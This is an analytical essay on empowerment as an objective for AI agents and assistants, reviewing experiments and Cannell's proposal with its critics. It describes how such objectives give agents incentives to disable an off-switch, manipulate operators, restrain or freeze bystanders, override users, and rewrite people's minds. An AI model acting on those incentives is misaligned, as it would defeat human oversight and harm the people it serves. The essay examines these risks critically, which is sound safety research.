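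- If the model includes the wire, all actions have the same result once it is unplugged, so the score is 0 and the agent has a reason to guard it.
- If the state also includes the memory where the program writes its commands, an unplugged agent with 64 bits of such memory can still score 64 bits.

Cannell's remedy is a learned self-model that represents action as physical influence instead of tying it to a particular memory location. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is best thought of as an agent only if its empowerment and plasticity are both above zero. By that test, the machine stops being an agent when the wire is unplugged, even though its program is still running.

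An agent with an accurate self-model has a direct reason to preserve itself, because no state scores lower than one in which it can no longer act. Even a small risk of shutdown lowers the score. Suppose an agent can bring about eight outcomes, but with probability 0.1 someone switches it off first. Its capacity is then 0.9 × log₂ 8, or 2.7 bits, compared with 3 bits if the switch did not work. A greedy agent that could disable the switch would therefore do so, gaining 0.3 bits, unless another action offered more. Its caution extends only as far as its horizon, because a shutdown scheduled for just after that has no effect on the score.

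#### Actions that the agent cannot work out

Cannell's cryptocurrency example raises a harder problem. A private key is a secret number that lets anyone who enters it spend the money in a wallet. Suppose the money could buy any one of 1,000 things, and the horizon is long enough to type the key and make a purchase. If only purchases count as outcomes, an agent that doesn't know the key can still reach 1,001 of them, including buying nothing, because its possible action sequences include typing the key. Its empowerment is 9.97 bits. An agent that knows the key has the same outcomes and the same empowerment. The exact formula therefore gives the first agent no reason to earn the money or steal the key.

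POWER has the same defect, since some policy picks the winning lottery ticket. Turner and colleagues propose a version for limited agents that replaces the optimal policy with a function, "pol", which returns the best policy the agent knows for each reward function. They illustrate it with two rooms that each have an astronomical number of actions. In the left room, half the actions lead to one outcome and the other half lead to a second. In the right room, one action leads to a third outcome, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. Ordinary POWER favours the right room for most reward functions because that room has three outcomes. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so the left room gives it more power in practice.

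A similar repair for empowerment would restrict the maximisation. The definition that Abel and colleagues use, which *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) sets beside the older ones, takes the maximum over a set Λ of permitted agents. A designer could let Λ contain only agents that choose each action within a fixed number of computing steps. This would still allow an agent that types the right private key, because a very short program can do so without calculating anything. Λ would have to contain only programs that this agent could find, given what it knows now and the time and memory it has for searching. The definition would need a model of the agent's knowledge, limits on the computation used to find a program and to run it, and a rule for programs that the agent would find only by luck. Estimates from random sampling and from learned skills are rough versions of this,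 since they count only what the agent has found by chance or practised.

Cannell expects any powerful AI to overcome such problems, because it will need a realistic model of itself to plan. But repairing the definition so that the score depends on what the agent can work out gives the agent more reason to learn secrets, buy faster computers and improve its own search, since all of these can raise its score. The exact formula gives the agent much less reason to do these things, because the formula already credits it with the results of calculations it could never perform.

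### Other agents as channels and as noise

Suppose a porter moves a crate to whichever of eight rooms an agent names. This gives the agent 3 bits of influence over the crate. If the porter ignored the agent and chose rooms at random, the agent would have none. If he also switched the agent's own lamps on and off, he would reduce the influence the agent had without him.

For two agents that push on a shared physical system, the Gaussian formula becomes

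C₁ = ½ log₂(1 + g₁₁²P₁/(N + g₁₂²P₂))

P₁ and P₂ are the agents' power budgets, N is the variance of the sensor noise, g₁₁ is the first agent's gain on its own outcome, and g₁₂ is the second agent's gain on that outcome. Suppose both budgets are 15, N is 1, g₁₁ is 1 and g₁₂ is 0.5. The first agent's empowerment is then 1.03 bits, compared with 2 bits if it were alone. It can recover the difference by weakening the second agent or by cutting the link between them.

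*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* applies this idea to simulated groups. To compute the scores, each agent in turn divides its power budget as best suits itself, given how the others have divided theirs, until no agent can gain by changing. Each agent then chooses the real action that most increases its own score at the next step, assuming the others do nothing.

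In the first experiment, an elastic tendon connected the tips of two pendulums. Each agent turned its own hinge, sensed only its own angle and had a horizon of 1.3 seconds. When one motor was much stronger, its agent tended to swing its pendulum upright and hold it there, and the tendon's pull restricted the weaker agent. When the motors were similarly strong, both pendulums could reach the top together, although each agent generally had less empowerment there than an agent that dominated its partner. The same objective produced either cooperation or dominance, depending on the relative strength of the motors.

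The second experiment used a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. Without further control, the agents aligned, and their average empowerment fell because each lost control of its heading. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In earlier simulations by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, agents that maximised the number of different views they could reach formed a cohesive, aligned flock. The two objectives are closely related, but the agents sensed different things, and the groups behaved in nearly opposite ways.

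### Resources and control over people

Whether an agent that keeps its options open will also accumulate resources depends on how fast it can use those resources. Suppose it can now hold several tokens, each good for one of the eight goods, and can spend one per step with a horizon of ten steps. If only the final number of each good counts, one token gives 3.17 bits of empowerment, two give 5.49 and ten give 15.42. An eleventh adds nothing, because the agent could not spend it in time, so the agent has no reason to keep it. A longer horizon raises this limit, as does a larger set of actions. If the agent could spend any number of tokens in a single step, going from 100 tokens to 1,000 would add about 26 bits.

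Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note a general upper bound: empowerment cannot exceed the number of steps multiplied by log₂ of the number of actions, even if every state along the way counts. An agent with a single on/off output and a ten-step horizon can therefore never score more than 10 bits, however rich it becomes. Near that bound, it gains more from extra actuators than from extra wealth. The formula thus supports accumulating only what the agent can turn into distinguishable outcomes within its horizon, rather than everything.

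It also gives little support to the idea that the agent would use what it gathers. Turner and colleagues recall Marvin Minsky's story of a machine that turns the planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. An agent that maximises its empowerment would have a reason to gain control of the material. But if the conversion were irreversible, a far-sighted agent that could count conversion among its options would leave the material unconverted, just as it kept the token.

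How the agent would treat people is the least settled question. Thorstad cites an argument by Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humanity might close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. The formula supports this only for people who respond predictably to the agent, as the obedient porter does. Someone who acts unpredictably on things the agent is trying to control adds noise, so the agent gains empowerment by isolating or restraining that person.

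These incentives can combine in the off-switch example. Disabling the switch gives the agent 3 bits. If the agent could instead reliably persuade the operator to press the switch or leave it alone, "off" would become a ninth outcome under its control, and its score would be 3.17 bits. It would then prefer controlling the operator of a working switch to disabling the switch. This follows from the formula in a world with one operator and nine outcomes. The formula does not establish that a capable system could gain such control over real people, or that it would find nothing that scored higher. The pendulum and flock experiments do not test these claims, because their agents could not persuade anyone and sensed only their own angle or heading.

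## Assistants that maximise one person's empowerment

An agent that maximises its own empowerment has a reason to restrain anyone who acts unpredictably on things it is trying to control. Several research groups have kept the measure and changed its subject. The AI still chooses what to do, but it scores each state by a person's influence instead of its own. Human empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to what follows:

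E_H(s) = max over p(a_H) of I(A_H; S′ | s)

The AI's behaviour is part of this channel because it affects the result of the person's action. An assistant can therefore raise the score by unlocking a door, even if it doesn't know where the person wants to go.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person, B and C lead to different places, and D leads to the same place as C. A robot that infers goals may wrongly conclude that the person wants B and open only that door. A robot that maximises human empowerment opens both B and C, because also opening A or D wouldn't increase the person's empowerment. If the person can also stay put, opening B alone gives them 1 bit of empowerment, and opening both B and C gives them 1.58 bits.

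The score also affects how an assistant helps. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot could carry the person past or move the objects aside. A person who is carried reaches the far end, but their own actions make no difference on the way, so clearing the path scores higher.

### Three heuristics in place of Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of 1942 forbid a robot to harm a human or to let one come to harm, require it to obey orders, and require it to protect itself, with the earlier laws taking precedence. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, object that robots cannot reliably interpret a word like "harm", whose meaning even courts dispute. They propose three channel capacities that a robot could compute instead:

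| Heuristic | Input | Output | Rough counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | Human's actions | Human's sensors | Safety (First Law) |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | Human's actions | Robot's sensors | Obedience (Second Law) |
| Robot empowerment | Robot's actions | Robot's sensors | Self-preservation (Third Law) |

They do not offer these as a complete ethics for robots, and they expect a robot to have some other main task.

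In one of their simulations, a laser blocks a person's path but cannot hurt the robot. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands next to the person and gets in the way. When the robot is far away, its exact position does not affect the score, so the robot has no reason to come back. It also has no reason to stand in the beam until the person is close enough to pass the laser within the horizon.

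Transfer empowerment is meant to keep the robot within the person's influence. A robot that copies the person's movements whenever the person is in view scores well, and the person can learn to steer it by gestures. The score depends only on how reliably the robot responds, so a robot that always moved in the opposite direction would score just as high.

These heuristics can conflict. Salge and Polani simulate a robot that shuts down when a person comes too close. Near the shutdown distance, the person can stop the robot by stepping forward, which raises transfer empowerment and lowers the robot's own empowerment. With the numbers from the earlier off-switch example, the robot's own empowerment is 2.7 bits within stopping range and 3 bits outside it, while transfer empowerment is 1 bit within range and 0 outside. If the designer weights the two equally, the totals are 3.7 and 3, so the robot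 stays where the person can stop it. If the designer gives the robot's own empowerment four times the weight, the totals are 11.8 and 12, so the robot moves out of range.

Ranking the heuristics as Asimov ranked his laws doesn't work either. Salge and Polani point out that some small gain in human empowerment is nearly always available, so the robot would never act on the other two. In a dungeon game they describe, a companion character maximised a weighted sum of the three. When enemies threatened both it and the player, it saved itself first, let the player take minor damage, and then removed the enemies. This breaks Asimov's order, but the player may well prefer a slight wound to losing a companion.

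Salge and Polani conjecture that maximising human empowerment over a long enough horizon would also produce the other two behaviours, since a working, responsive robot adds to a person's future options. They did not test this. A long horizon can also make all states score the same, as it did in the maze. They note that a robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet but would undervalue restrictions that prevent damage much later, such as environmental laws. The robot also needs a model of what the person can do and perceive. If the model includes only the person's position, the robot protects only their freedom to move.

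### Clearing blocks and landing a spacecraft

The first experiments with human empowerment used small networks that learned one simple world at a time. Their success rates therefore don't indicate what current assistants can do, but the experiments show what kind of behaviour the score rewards.

Du and colleagues add human empowerment, with a weight c, to whatever general reward the assistant already has, such as a reward for avoiding collisions:

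R = R_original + c × E_H

In their grid world, a simulated person heads for a goal that the assistant cannot see. Heavy blocks trap the person, and the assistant can move a block to any adjacent free cell. The assistant estimates the person's empowerment by simulating 1,000 random trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of person and blocks. The researchers compared it with assistants that inferred the goal from the person's movements. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

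| Assistant | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers goal from two candidates, one correct | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers goal from two candidates, neither correct | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Infers goal, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.10) | 100% (1.91) |

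Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and neither made further progress. An assistant that maximises empowerment has a reason to move such a block, because it limits where the person can go. This assistant is more reliable but can be slower. From the centre, the person it helped needed almost twice as many steps as a person whose assistant had a short and correct list of goals.

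The second task was *Lunar Lander*, a game in which a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot can override the player's inputs. It receives the spacecraft's state and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags. Du and colleagues trained one copilot on landing success alone and another on landing success plus a bonus for empowerment. Computing the capacity would have been too slow for training with live players, so they used the variance of the craft's final position over ten random simulations as the bonus.

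Variance is a loose substitute for capacity. If a player can send the craft only to −10 or +10 on a line, with equal probability, the variance is 100 and the player has 1 bit of control. If the player can send it to any of the 21 whole numbers from −10 to +10, with equal probability, the variance drops to about 37 but the player has 4.4 bits of control. Random gusts also increase the variance while reducing the player's control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes weak noise that is the same everywhere.

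Twenty people played 50 episodes with each copilot. They landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the one that received the empowerment bonus, a statistically significant difference. On a seven-point scale, they agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55). They also rated it higher for the control it left them (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. The study therefore supports the claim about performance better than the claim about autonomy. Both copilots also received a reward for landing in the right place, so the experiment tested empowerment as an addition to a task reward.

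The result depended on the weight, which the researchers set to 0.001 after trying values up to 10. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A craft can reach many places from the air but not once it has landed, so landing reduces its options, as spending the token did in the earlier example. The copilot kept those options open even though the player wanted to land.

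### Opening a door and blocking a passage

*AvE* needs a simulator in which to try out the person's actions. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn only by watching. They call the agent it helps the leader and define three measures of the leader's choice:

- Discrete choice is the number of states that the leader might be in after n steps, given how it behaves.
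- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, H(S_{t+n} | s_t). It can never exceed the logarithm of discrete choice.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, H(π_L(a|s)).

The helper maximises the discounted sum of one of these measures of choice over time. Because the state of the world includes the helper, a simple calculation of entropic choice would reward the helper for moving at random. The method avoids this by calculating entropic choice as if the helper's actions were already known.

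Entropic choice equals mutual information only when actions have deterministic results, because it does not subtract the uncertainty that remains once the leader has acted. If a leader on ice lands on one of four cells at random, whichever way it steps, its entropic choice is 2 bits and its empowerment is 0. Unlike empowerment, which depends on what the leader could do, the choice measures also depend on what it actually does. A leader that is indifferent between four actions has 2 bits of immediate choice, while one that takes its favourite action 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent of the time has only 0.24 bits. Taken literally, immediate choice rewards a helper for keeping the leader in situations where it has no strong preference, although Franzmeyer and colleagues found that it often worked well.

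In one of their grid worlds, a door separates the leader from an apple and stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. A helper that maximises the leader's choice has a reason to go to the switch and stay there, because the leader can reach more cells when the door is open. In another grid world, the door is always open and the apple lies in a dead end, so the helper only has to keep out of the way. But a helper with a short horizon blocked the entrance to the dead end.

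Whether the helper obstructs the leader can depend on the horizon used to calculate empowerment. Suppose a square room of nine cells opens, in the middle of one side, onto a dead-end passage of three cells. The leader can step in four directions or stay put, and it wants to stand at the far end of the passage. The helper controls a gate at the entrance to the passage and never learns the leader's goal. With a horizon of two steps, the leader can reach 3 cells from the far end and 7 from just outside a shut gate, so a helper with a discount factor of 0.9 shuts the gate. With a horizon of six steps, the leader can reach all 12 cells if the gate is open and 9 if it is shut, so the helper leaves it open.

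Franzmeyer and colleagues report that, across three environments, their helpers performed about as well as helpers trained directly on the leader's reward, and sometimes better. In these tasks, a leader with more freedom to move usually earned more reward.

### Learning how much a person's actions matter

Counting states is impractical when the assistant sees images or a busy scene. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the count with effective empowerment, the quantity that Song and colleagues later used to measure language-model agents:

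E = expected sum over t of γᵗ I(A_H,t ; S⁺ | s_t)

A_H,t is the person's action at time t, and S⁺ is the state after a random number of further steps, about ten on average if γ is 0.9. As before, the measure depends on how the person actually behaves, not on what they could do.

The assistant estimates the person's empowerment from experience, much as Song and colleagues' method does. Its reward is large when knowing the person's action helps identify what came later. This method let the researchers train assistants for *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen.

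They also prove the theorem that Song and colleagues adapted, in which effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the person's average reward. It has three conditions:

- The person's reward function comes from a distribution that favours no state over any other.
- The person chooses better actions more often, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the value of each action.
- The discount factor is close enough to 1.

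The first condition is the hardest to meet, because people care about only some outcomes, just as real tasks reward only a few states. The theorem also concerns an average over all the rewards a person might have had, so it guarantees nothing for any particular person. Because it gives only a lower bound on the reward, an assistant could raise that bound while the reward itself fell.

### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

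*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write programs. An assistant that suggests too much code makes decisions the programmer would rather make, and the programmer then has to find and undo them. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable code and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

During training, a language model estimates how probable the next stretch of code is at a given point in an existing program, and the assistant learns to suggest the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold. By typing a stretch with a probability of 0.9, the programmer would convey only about 0.15 bits. A choice between four equally likely continuations carries 2 bits, and the assistant leaves it to the programmer. The researchers fine-tuned each assistant on 4,138 examples derived from submissions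 to Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and needed no ratings from users.

In a study with 18 people, participants preferred the Empower assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and their acceptance rate was 31 per cent higher. In larger tests, where another language model played the programmer, the Empower assistants' average success rate was almost three times that of assistants trained only to imitate the code. In one set of results for three assistants with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the simulated programmer solved 17 to 18 per cent of the problems. Empower also beat all the baselines on a second measure, which gives less credit when the programmer has to read and write more.

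These are good results for a cheap training method, but they support a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. The system computes how predictable a piece of text is, without calculating a capacity or using any later state of the world. The link to empowerment is the argument that people lose little influence when a machine makes the choice they would almost certainly have made. Predictable code can still have serious consequences. If most programs overwrite an old file without asking, this training encourages the assistant to write code that does the same, even when the file matters. The study also compared users' experience over short tasks, so it did not test whether they keep more control of a large project over months.

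### The person outside the score

The objectives of all these assistants measure only one person's influence. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines the effect on someone else in the same building. Its grid worlds contain a user, a bystander and an assistant that learns to raise the user's empowerment. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to their own goal, and neither loses anything when the other succeeds.

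The estimate counts only the influence of the user's first action. For each possible first action, the program simulates three steps. Everyone else moves at random throughout, and the user moves at random after the first step. The program then calculates how many bits of information the user's final position gives about the first action, assuming all first actions are equally likely. This is mutual information for a fixed input distribution, so it can be lower than the channel capacity.

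In a typical layout, boxes trap the user in a corner near a narrow hallway. The assistant frees the user by pushing a box into the hallway, which shuts the bystander in, and it never pulls the box back. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside instead, but the objective didn't penalise trapping the bystander.

In the revised version of the paper, assistants that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 56 per cent of randomly generated environments. Assistants that knew the user's goal and tried to help the user reach it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 49 to 96 per cent. Helping a user reach a known goal can therefore be at least as bad for a bystander as maximising the user's empowerment. These percentages are not estimates for ordinary homes or offices, because the program that generated the layouts was designed to start the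 user where boxes could trap them.

The paper also states conditions under which the harm must occur. Call an action a trade-off if it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Suppose the assistant takes such actions η more times than a reference assistant would, for example one that acts at random, and that all its other effects give the bystander back at most ε. The bystander then ends up worse off whenever

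η × δ > ε

If the assistant makes two extra trade-offs that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by 0.3 bits, and its other effects raise it by at most 0.5 bits, the bystander loses at least 0.1 bits overall. The proof simply adds up these gains and losses. It doesn't show how often a trained assistant will make such trade-offs, which only the experiments address. In the experiments, the harm arose where one box could block a bottleneck, such as the hallway, and cut off a large area.

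In a further experiment, the assistant could move any box from a distance and freeze the bystander for four steps. Its only objective was the user's empowerment, but it learned to use the freeze more and more during training, probably because an unpredictable bystander adds noise to the user's channel. If the bystander occupies a doorway half the time, a user who can step into it or stay put has 0.32 bits of empowerment. This rises to 1 bit when the assistant freezes the bystander somewhere else. The assistant therefore has an incentive to restrain other people for the user's benefit, just as an agent maximising its own empowerment has an incentive to restrain them for its own.

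Letting the assistant push boxes but not pull them did not solve the problem, because it helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much. The researchers also tried having the assistant maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. They tested this in 110 versions of one floor plan that differed in where the goal and its key were placed. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also collected more reward, but the user collected significantly less than with an assistant that served only them.

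A sum also permits the original harm whenever the user gains more than the bystander loses. If blocking the hallway gives the user 1 bit and takes 0.5 bits from the bystander, the joint assistant still blocks it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* adds that the remedy may not extend to a crowd, because the assistant would have to know which actions are available to everyone nearby. The assistant could still disempower a bystander whom the designer left out of the sum.

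## The proposal to have a superintelligence empower humanity

Jacob Cannell proposes the same kind of objective for an AI serving all of humanity instead of one user. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he argues that a superhuman AI would not need a detailed model of human values, because it could empower us instead. The essay contains no new experiments. Cannell relies on the idea that agents with many different goals seek power, and cites the grid-world helpers of Franzmeyer and colleagues as an early test. He gives much of the detail in his replies to critics in the comments.

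His argument has five steps:

1. Power helps with nearly every long-term goal. Someone who wants to write symphonies and someone who wants to cure a disease both benefit from health, money, knowledge and allies.
2. The further ahead a person plans, the more the best plan for their goals resembles the best plan for increasing their power.
3. Any very capable AI will have a model of the world that includes itself and other agents, and will have some workable way to estimate empowerment.
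4. A designer can apply that estimate to people instead of to the AI. A selfish AI would predict possible futures and choose the one in which it has the most power. An altruistic AI would do the same with people's power.
5. Since power serves people's long-term goals, whatever those are, the altruistic AI serves them without having to learn what they are.

For part of this argument, Cannell claims that at least one of four statements must be true. Either agents with different goals do not converge on seeking power, or an empowerment motive is of no use to an advanced AI, or such an AI will not model itself and others, or the difference between an altruistic and a selfish AI is essentially whose empowerment it maximises. One commenter objected that all four could be false. Even if the last is true, it shows only that the altruistic design is a small change from the selfish one. Whether the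 result would be good depends on steps 2 and 5.

### From "useful for most goals" to "safe to maximise"

In the comments, Cannell writes step 2 as an approximate equation:

f(Σ βᵗ P(wₜ)) ≈ f(Σ βᵗ V(wₜ)) as β approaches 1

Here wₜ is the state of the world at time t, V is what the person truly values, P is their power, β is the discount factor, and f is a procedure that turns either sum into a plan. If the equation holds, a sufficiently patient planner chooses the same plan for both sums. Cannell attributes this to "convergence to empowerment theorems" and claims it only for a wide class of values. Turner and colleagues' theorems do not establish it, and in one of their counterexamples the action that leads to less POWER is usually optimal.

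Suppose a woman has ten years to live and one unit of money. Each year she can save, which doubles her money, or spend everything on what she loves. Her best plan is to save for nine years and spend 512 units in the tenth. An AI that judges each year by how much money she has at the end of it would have her save in the tenth year too. The two plans agree in nine years out of ten, but the AI's plan gives her none of what she loves. If she had a hundred years, the plans would agree in 99 of them, and the AI's plan would still give her none of it.

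Cannell is right that patience makes the plans more alike. But power is useful for most goals because it helps early in a plan, and an objective that is safe to maximise must also lead to a good end state. *Convergence and Compromise* similarly argues that people with different ideas of a good life agree that health, wealth and autonomy are useful, but that this agreement will probably break down once they have as much of these as they can use and turn to what they value for its own sake.

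Cannell considers the objection from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops tracking its target when someone optimises it. He replies that empowerment is unusually robust because it is close to the median of all self-interested goals. He also argues that, because human values drift and errors in modelling them compound, an AI that handled this uncertainty correctly would end up with a very broad distribution over future values. Maximising empowerment would then be equivalent to serving that distribution.

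This reasoning ignores things we already know about human values. They could change a lot and people would still prefer a good meal to one that makes them ill. A person who can order any of eight good meals has 3 bits of empowerment. A person who can order any of nine meals that each cause a different illness has 3.17 bits, provided the illnesses don't affect their later options. An AI that treated all tastes as equally likely would prefer to give people the second menu.

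Another commenter imagines an AI that forces a person to sit in front of a box. The box encrypts whatever the person does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person has enormous influence as the formula defines it, but little chance of getting a universe they would like. The commenter adds that people often want less power than they could have. They may want others to have some, or want to be unable to destroy the sun with a typo.

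### The outcomes that Cannell accepts

Cannell says in his opening lines that he hopes to become posthuman, so he does not regard every strange consequence of his proposal as an objection. He expects an altruistic AI to favour uploading human minds into computers, because a dead person has no empowerment and a mind that can move between machines may be much harder to kill.

The strength of this incentive depends on the discount factor. Suppose a person has a 1 per cent chance of dying each year, an upload has a 0.01 per cent chance, and both have the same constant empowerment while alive. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, uploading roughly doubles the discounted sum of empowerment. With 0.999, it multiplies the sum by ten. A patient AI therefore has a strong reason to upload people even if they can do nothing new afterwards. Cannell expects the AI to advocate uploading, but the formula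 has no term for consent, so a refusal matters only through its effect on the person's later influence.

He also finds it plausible that such an AI would want to reduce the biological population, which he describes as a continuation of the trend towards smaller families in rich, educated societies. If the AI served a fixed set of people, he writes, it might seek to end reproduction, because children would use resources that could otherwise empower people in that set, and the children's own empowerment would not count. He expects this incentive to weaken the wider the group the AI serves, up to humanity in general.

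Cannell thinks the AI might also change people's minds. Early on, it would do better to improve itself, although persuading people to pursue their own future power would be "fairly low hanging fruit". Later, human minds could become the main limit on human power, and the AI would then seek to alter them. He considers such changes likely to be in our long-term interest. He grants that full optimisation might eventually strip away some human values, but not most of them. In his view, much of what people enjoy, including status, curiosity and many video games, serves empowerment, with sex the clearest exception.

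His most hopeful outcome is that the AI makes itself unnecessary. Once people have been uploaded, it might conclude that giving them all of its computing power would empower them most, and do so.

#### People who want to stop

A commenter, JenniferRM, asks what the AI would do if, after 500 years of climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, she wanted to die. Cannell answers that an AI concerned only with her empowerment would never want her to give up, but that by then she might be so powerful that its wishes no longer mattered. An AI serving all of humanity might also tolerate some suicides, because they would hardly lower humanity's total empowerment. JenniferRM replies that if she has to overpower or negotiate with the AI to get something she validly wants, the proposal has failed.

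Cannell then argues that any well-aligned AI would prevent suicide. He imagines a happy man, Bob, who becomes suicidal when a cosmic ray causes a brain tumour. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted someone to intervene, and afterwards he would probably accept a cure. This is a good argument for treating Bob, but it depends on what he wants before and after the tumour and on whether a cure exists. The argument can't justify an empowerment objective, which ignores these facts and would give the same score if Bob had decided to die after centuries of reflection. Another commenter points out that euthanasia is legal in several countries.

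Less drastic choices raise the same problem. A tourist in a submarine and an environmentalist tied to a tree have both given up options on purpose. Another commenter says that at some point people want to commit to a decision and its consequences.

### Steiner's objection: resources that nobody may spend

In a comment on Cannell's essay, Charlie Steiner argues that an AI that only wants a person to be powerful doesn't care what the power is for. It opposes using up power, and would like to persuade or rewrite the person into wanting power as an end in itself. Steiner compares changes in a person's values to water running downhill. Some of it collects in a nearby pond, but water that reaches the ocean has lost all trace of its source, because too many rivers lead there. In the same way, a kind person, a sadist and a machine devoted to paperclips would all end up alike.

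Cannell denies that the AI would have any reason to change a person's long-term goals, but an objective that adds up scores over time could give it one. A person's goals affect which states they will reach later, and the objective includes the scores of those states. Cannell is right about the score of the person's present state, which doesn't depend on their goals.

The token in the earlier example is worth 3.17 bits at each step until its owner spends it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a person who never spends it contributes 31.7 bits to the summed objective, while a person who spends it immediately contributes only the 3.17 bits of the present step. If the AI could persuade the second person never to spend the token, it would gain 28.5 bits. Steiner's fear therefore follows from the summed objective whenever people would otherwise use up their power.

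One of Cannell's replies about spending is that much of it converts one kind of power into another. Money spent on an evening with friends buys social influence, and the submarine trip provides knowledge and a good story. Similarly, he argues that Du and colleagues' hovering copilot would land if the game included limited fuel and years of life after the landing. This reasoning is correct and removes many apparent conflicts, but it doesn't cover purchases that lead to nothing further, such as Cannell's own example of an expensive meal eaten alone at home.

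He also suggests giving the AI the same discount rate as the person. The AI would then give less weight to the distant future, but the owner would still have to keep the token, because enjoying what it buys doesn't count toward the AI's objective at any discount rate.

His better suggestion is to have the AI learn people's short-term values and use empowerment only for the long term, which is why his title includes "almost". The two are hard to balance. Suppose the AI has learned to value the solitary dinner at 1, and paying for it lowers the person's empowerment by 0.01 bits in every later step. The total loss of empowerment is 0.01/(1 − γ).

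| Discount factor γ | Value of the dinner | Total empowerment lost | The AI's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | Buy the dinner |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | Indifferent |
| 0.999 | 1 | 10 | Save the money |

Cannell's convergence argument needs a discount factor close to 1, and with such a discount factor the AI would decide against the dinner. A designer could compensate by giving learned values more weight, but those values would then determine what people may buy, and errors in them would matter again. Cannell adds that posthumans could have such pleasures for free, but this helps only if everything people want for its own sake becomes free.

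In a later exchange with Steven Byrnes, Cannell suggested that the AI could maximise human empowerment as of a fixed date, such as 2048. It would then have no reason to control how people spent that empowerment in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid the spending problem. In the earlier example, the AI would stop controlling the woman's savings after the ninth year, and she could spend the 512 units. Until then, however, the AI would oppose any spending that would leave people less powerful on the chosen date. It would also have a reason to make any change to their minds that would leave them more powerful by that date, whatever they would want to do afterwards.

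### Byrnes's objections: a turtle, and two ways to spend Monday

In his comment on the essay, Byrnes doubts three separate claims: that a human-level AI will probably have learned a robust concept of empowerment, that training could make it pursue humanity's empowerment, and that the result would be good.

Byrnes argues against the idea that empowerment is a robust concept by asking how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. He has no idea, although he understands the word "empower" perfectly well. An AI would learn the word from everyday examples of people helping people, which give no clear method for extending it to strange futures. Byrnes would prefer researchers to write down a formula themselves, give it a new name, and train the AI on many worked examples.

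Cannell answers that the AI would not have to learn the concept, because empowerment would be its built-in utility function. This meets the objection about learning, but the designer must still describe the turtle by choosing its possible actions and a time horizon. The formula then gives a definite answer, which depends on those choices. If the turtle can step in four directions or stay still, its one-step empowerment cannot exceed 2.32 bits. It already has that much in the middle of an open tank, so the trillion dollars cannot increase it. Over a longer horizon, the money could increase the turtle's empowerment by buying a larger tank. If the AI may also alter the turtle's body, an implant that set 100 switches at once would provide 100 bits, although the turtle would understand none of them.

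Byrnes asks exactly what training signal would make an AI care about people's power. A person who notices that someone else is helpless may find the thought unpleasant, but can relieve that feeling by helping, by avoiding the thought, or by deciding that the other person doesn't matter. Cannell replies that he does not claim to have solved this problem, and that a selfish AI also needs a utility function tied to the right things in its world model.

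The shared difficulty is not very reassuring, because a selfish AI can directly access its own commands and test what they do, while an AI that serves people has to infer which parts of its model are people and what they can do. A mistake there could leave it serving something else, and might stay hidden. Cannell expects altruistic and selfish AIs to seek power in similar ways at first, so people would find it very hard to tell them apart by what they say or do. He suggests testing them in simulated worlds and examining their internal workings. He expects their plans to diverge later, perhaps over uploading, which an altruistic AI would support and a selfish one would not.

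Byrnes challenges the claim that the result would be good by comparing two things the AI could do on Monday. It could gather resources and give them to a person on Tuesday, to use for the rest of their life. Or it could brainwash the person into being power-hungry, so that from Tuesday they gather more resources themselves. Both leave the person more powerful, and Byrnes asks how the formula would distinguish between them.

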